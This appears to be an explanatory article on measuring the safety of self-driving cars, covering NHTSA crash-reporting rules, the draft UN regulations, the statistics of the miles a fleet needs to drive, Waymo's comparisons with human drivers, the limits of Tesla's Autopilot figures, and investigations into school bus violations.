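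For most comparisons it makes sense to set limits on serious failures first, reject any system that exceeds them, and report the remaining measures separately, adding a combined score only if someone needs a ranking. In the interactive scenarios with replayed traffic, the hybrid beats PPO on all six measures, so it is the better planner there however the measures are weighted. Neither PDM nor PPO beats the other on every measure, so a tester who ranks them has to state how many extra collisions they would accept for each additional finished journey.

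## Counting failures on public roads

Failures are harder to count on public roads than in a simulator, where a tester can run one scenario hundreds of times and log the position of every vehicle. On public roads, serious failures are rare, nobody controls the traffic, and a failure enters the statistics only if somebody reports it. Calculating a failure rate also requires a measure of exposure, usually miles driven, which often only the company that runs the cars knows.

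### What people count

| Outcome | Who establishes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Test driver and company | Depends on the route and on how cautious the driver is |
| Any contact | Company, from the car's sensors | Nobody knows how often human drivers scrape a kerb or a bumper |
| Police-reported crash | People involved and police | Many crashes never reach the police |
| Injury | People involved, police or insurers | Ranges from a sore neck to a permanent disability |
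| Airbag deployment | The car's electronics | Hitting a pedestrian often sets off no airbag |
| Death | Public authorities | Too rare for most fleets to measure |

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving. California's testing rules required companies to report one if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take over immediately, but each company judged which takeovers qualified. A company could lower its count by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. A driver who isn't watching the road, like the operator in the Tempe crash, produces no disengagement. Disengagements also can't be used to track a system from testing into driverless service, because there is no driver to take over.

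Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made better use of takeovers by simulating what would have happened if the test driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, of which 18 actually happened and 29 occurred only in simulation. Counting only actual contacts would have left out more than 60% of the total. The simulated contacts are weaker evidence, however, because they depend on assumptions about how everyone else would have moved.

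### The US crash-reporting order

Companies in the United States report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current reporting thresholds, which took effect on 16 June 2025. They differ between automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and Level 2 driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a person supervises.

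| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 5 days | 5 days |
| Someone taken to hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 5 days | 5 days |
| Any vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Damage up to $1,000, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Monthly | No report |
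| Damage up to $1,000, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

(Each row assumes that none of the rows above it applies.)

A crash here means a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The car under report does not have to touch anything. It is enough that it may have contributed to the crash, for example by braking suddenly before the two cars behind it collide with each other.

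The system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash therefore stays on the record even if the driver took control ten seconds before impact. An attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the car rejected it.

The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the 2025 amendment as a significant easing of some duties. Before the amendment, companies had to report serious crashes within one day. They also had to report Level 2 crashes in which the only serious result was a tow-away, and there was no $1,000 threshold. A fall in reports after June 2025 therefore would not by itself show that the cars improved. NHTSA also found that, in earlier reports, companies had filed some driver assistance systems as automated driving and vice versa, and it is still working with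 them on corrections.

The reports contain no mileage, so they can't be used on their own to calculate crashes per mile. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the written account, outsiders will often struggle to work out who caused the crash.

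In 2026, NHTSA sought approval in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* to continue the collection for three more years. A public comment posted by Class Weekly supports the extension but objects that the companies are the only source of their own safety data, a gap that grows as their fleets grow. The order carries fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Fines discourage companies from hiding a crash that police or a newspaper might reveal, but are less of a deterrent to hiding a scrape that only the car recorded.

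### The UN regulation

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, a global technical regulation, suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text of No. 185 on 28 July and gave member countries six months from its notice to object, so the objection period runs into 2027.

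Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, a written safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much therefore depends on how a reportable event is defined. Manufacturers must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

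The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, criticised the thresholds in the draft of early 2026. One was an injury that needs "medical attention", which the Alliance said could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. The US threshold is transport to a hospital, so a bruised wrist might be reportable under the draft but not in the US. The draft's threshold for damage was a tow-away. The Alliance objected that a slight knock to a sensor can leave an automated car undrivable, and asked for thresholds like those in the US order. But NHTSA also requires a report within five days when an automated car's crash ends in a tow-away, so copying the US order would change little on this point.

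The draft texts also required manufacturers to report failures to meet the regulation's own requirements, and drafters disagreed about whether a collision counts as such a failure. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* would delete "collision" from the examples, because other road users cause some collisions and some can't be avoided. According to a second proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, collisions are reportable anyway as critical occurrences. Separating collisions from failures makes sense, because a regulator can then collect reports of every serious collision without first finding the car at fault.

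Two of the requirements concern behaviour, stating that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and "shall comply with traffic rules". The Alliance considers both too absolute for US law, where states and cities write traffic rules that often call for judgement. It would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk. It also objects that nobody has defined how to measure the general requirement to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". These objections to the wording are fair, but the rule on traffic law allows an illegal manoeuvre to count as a failure even when nobody gets hurt, which no threshold based on injuries or towing can do.

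### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a single failure of some kind. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of such a clean record is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n ≈ 3 / n

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this to the US death rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles:

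n = 3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. More common outcomes need far less driving:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A single death raises the first requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 580 million. Meeting these requirements shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

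The formula also assumes that the car stays the same, but companies update their software often. Last year's miles count towards this year's version only if the new version is at least as safe, which is part of what the tester wants to find out. The same problem arises when a company moves its cars to a snowier city or onto motorways.

By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver, according to company figures in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and they passed 200 million in February 2026. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of the cars during the first 170.7 million miles, the upper bound on their death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles. That is above the 2022 US rate of 1.34 given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), so even then, the data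 on deaths alone could not have shown that the cars were as safe as the average driver.

It can also be unclear which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. This was a fatal crash involving a Waymo, although the Waymo was stationary. When the expected total is around two deaths, including or excluding this one can completely change the result.

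### Waymo against human drivers

Comparisons with human drivers therefore use more common outcomes. Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published one at 7.1 million driverless miles in 2024. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published another, based on liability claims, at 25.3 million. The ranges below are a rough calculation that treats the human figure as exact:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% range |
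|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (7.1 million miles) | 15 | 33 | 55% | 25% to 75% |
| Any reported injury (7.1 million miles) | 4 | 20 | 80% | 49% to 95% |
| Property-damage claim (25.3 million miles) | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily-injury claim (25.3 million miles) | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The reduction ranges from 55% to 92%, depending on the outcome measured. Fault probably explains part of the difference. Police-reported crashes include those the car didn't cause, while a liability claim is a demand for payment from the car's side. Suppose other people cause half of the crashes an average driver is in, and a robotaxi can't avoid any of those. If the robotaxi never caused a crash itself, its crash rate would be only 50% lower than the average driver's, while its rate of justified claims would be 100% lower.

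The largest peer-reviewed comparison in the series covers 56.7 million miles and splits crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found the biggest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury also fell significantly. Intersection crashes with an injury fell by 96%.

#### The adjustments

The human figures in these studies are estimates, and the choice of unit alone can hide the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo had 15 police-reported crashes in 7.1 million miles, or 2.1 per million. A fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles per mile, which was about 4.7 per million for the roads Waymo used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the national human rate at 2.1 crashes per million miles, which makes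 Waymo look average. That rate counts a collision between two cars as one crash, even though it includes both drivers' miles.

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fair comparison between robotaxis and people has to account for road type. Suppose people crash once per million miles on motorways and five times per million miles on city streets. If they drive half their miles on each, they average three crashes per million miles. A robotaxi that stays on city streets and crashes four times per million miles has a crash rate 33% above that average but 20% below that of people on the same streets. Kusano and colleagues adjusted their benchmark for road type and vehicle type for this reason.

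Streets also differ within a city, and robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts. The insurance study matched its human drivers by postcode. Chen and Shladover (2024) instead compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers there, who do similar work in similar places.

**Under-reporting.** Waymo must report nearly every crash, but two people who dent each other's bumpers may just swap phone numbers. NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage, and 32% of those with an injury, never reach the police. To correct for this, researchers divide the police figure by the share that does get reported:

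corrected injury rate = reported rate / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 1.47 × reported rate

If the benchmark of 20 injury crashes includes a correction of this size, removing it lowers the benchmark to about 13.6 and Waymo's reduction from 80% to 71%. Waymo still has an advantage without the correction. The human total for crashes that only scratch the paint is mostly guesswork, so a comparison that counts any contact is much weaker.

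#### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo's own staff wrote the main studies and Waymo supplied the data. The claims study is less open to this objection because claims come from other drivers or injured pedestrians, who have a financial reason to file them. But Waymo co-wrote that study too, and people don't file a claim for every minor collision.

Critics also point out that the average human driver is an easy standard to beat, since the benchmark includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and people in twenty-year-old cars without automatic braking. The insurance study partly addresses this with a second benchmark of recent cars with modern driver assistance. Against these cars, Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, each two percentage points lower than against the first benchmark. The second benchmark accounts for the age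 of the cars but doesn't exclude drunk drivers. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder comparison and closer to the standard in the UN text.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem of company mileage by not using mileage. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from every company that reports to NHTSA, from 2021 to 2024, with the mix for human drivers. The result is consistent with Waymo's studies, since a type of crash whose rate falls faster than the total rate becomes a smaller share of crashes.

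Shares are easy to misread, though. Suppose human drivers have 30 intersection crashes and 70 other crashes over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet has 1 and 21 over the same distance. Non-intersection crashes make up 95% of the fleet's total, compared with 70% for human drivers, even though the fleet has 70% fewer of them. The shares would be the same if the fleet had 100 intersection crashes and 2,100 others, which is 22 times the human total. The study's approach can show where a system's crashes differ from people's, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

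There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had lower rates of injuries and liability claims than the average driver on the same kinds of roads. The reductions are larger than any plausible error in the benchmark could explain. The evidence is weaker for minor contacts, and the cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a conclusion about deaths.

### What Tesla's figures can support

Tesla's *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025 gives one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot driver assistance in use, one per 993,000 miles in Teslas without it, and a US average of one per 702,000 miles. These figures make Autopilot look more than six times as safe as driving a Tesla without it, and nine times as safe as the average car.

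The first difficulty is where people use it. Autopilot is mainly a motorway feature. Suppose every car, with or without it, crashes 0.2 times per million miles on motorways and once per million on other roads. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the rates are

with Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28

by hand: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76

Autopilot then appears 2.7 times as safe, even though it makes no difference on either kind of road. These numbers are invented, and road type may not explain the whole sixfold gap. Working out how much it explains would require crash counts and mileage for each kind of road.

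The definitions differ too. Tesla counts a crash if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and attributes it to Autopilot if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA uses a 30-second window. If Autopilot creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, NHTSA counts an Autopilot crash and Tesla counts a manual one. The US average comes from federal statistics based on police reports instead of signals from the car, and it covers a much older set of vehicles.

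Because a person supervises the system, its crash rate measures the driver and the software together. If the software steers toward a barrier once every 1,000 miles and the driver always corrects it, those errors don't raise the crash rate.

The figures support the narrow claim that Teslas had few airbag-level crashes per mile in the conditions where their owners chose to use Autopilot. If the mix of roads and drivers stayed stable, the figures could also show whether that rate changes from one quarter to the next. They can't show that Autopilot reduces crashes, that it would be safe without a driver, or that it is safer than Waymo's system, which has nobody at the wheel to correct it.

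Raw crash totals are also weak evidence against Tesla. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* notes that Tesla accounts for most of the Level 2 crash reports filed with NHTSA, and attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile.

### Failures without a crash

In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. Waymo finished updating the software on all affected cars on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December.

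On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether that repair worked. The agency wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the cars could pass the bus after first slowing or stopping. They might therefore have passed a test of whether they detect the bus and brake. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding in the inquiry.

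Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. If only collisions counted as failures, there were none before the update and there was nothing to recall. NHTSA's crash-reporting order wouldn't have required a report either. The cases came to light through video and the schools. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

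The absence of a collision is weak evidence of safety. If a car illegally passes 25 buses and hits nobody, the 95% upper bound on the chance of hitting someone is still about 11% per violation (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true figure is surely much lower, but that judgement comes almost entirely from knowing how often children step out from behind a bus.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations that occurred while the company's Full Self-Driving software, a supervised system, was in use. The violations included running red lights and driving into oncoming lanes. Of the 58 reports the agency had at the time, 14 involved a crash. Counting only crashes would have left out the other 44 reports, though the 14 might have been enough to start an inquiry.

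An earlier Tesla recall involved no known crashes. In 2022, the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A collision count would have recorded no failure because there were no known crashes, and a comparison with the developers' specification would have recorded none because Tesla had designed the cars to do this. The rolling stops count as failures only if the cars are required to obey traffic rules.

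Counts of violations, like counts of crashes, need a measure of exposure. Waymo's update could have reduced the rate of school bus violations even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period may have included more school days and more cars. In a hypothetical case with 10 violations in 5,000 encounters with stopped buses before the update and 15 in 15,000 after it, 60% of the violations would come after the update, but the rate would have halved. NHTSA's public filing doesn't show the total, and nobody has published the number of encounters. Even halving the rate would probably not be an adequate repair, because the rule protects children.

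Waymo replies that its cars have had no citations for school buses since March 2026. A citation is another narrow definition of failure, because a camera or police officer must catch the violation and someone must then decide to issue a ticket. Most schools also close for the summer, so the cars had few buses to pass in several of those months. To show with 95% confidence that its cars now pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 recorded encounters without a violation. It could get that count from its cars' own sensors.
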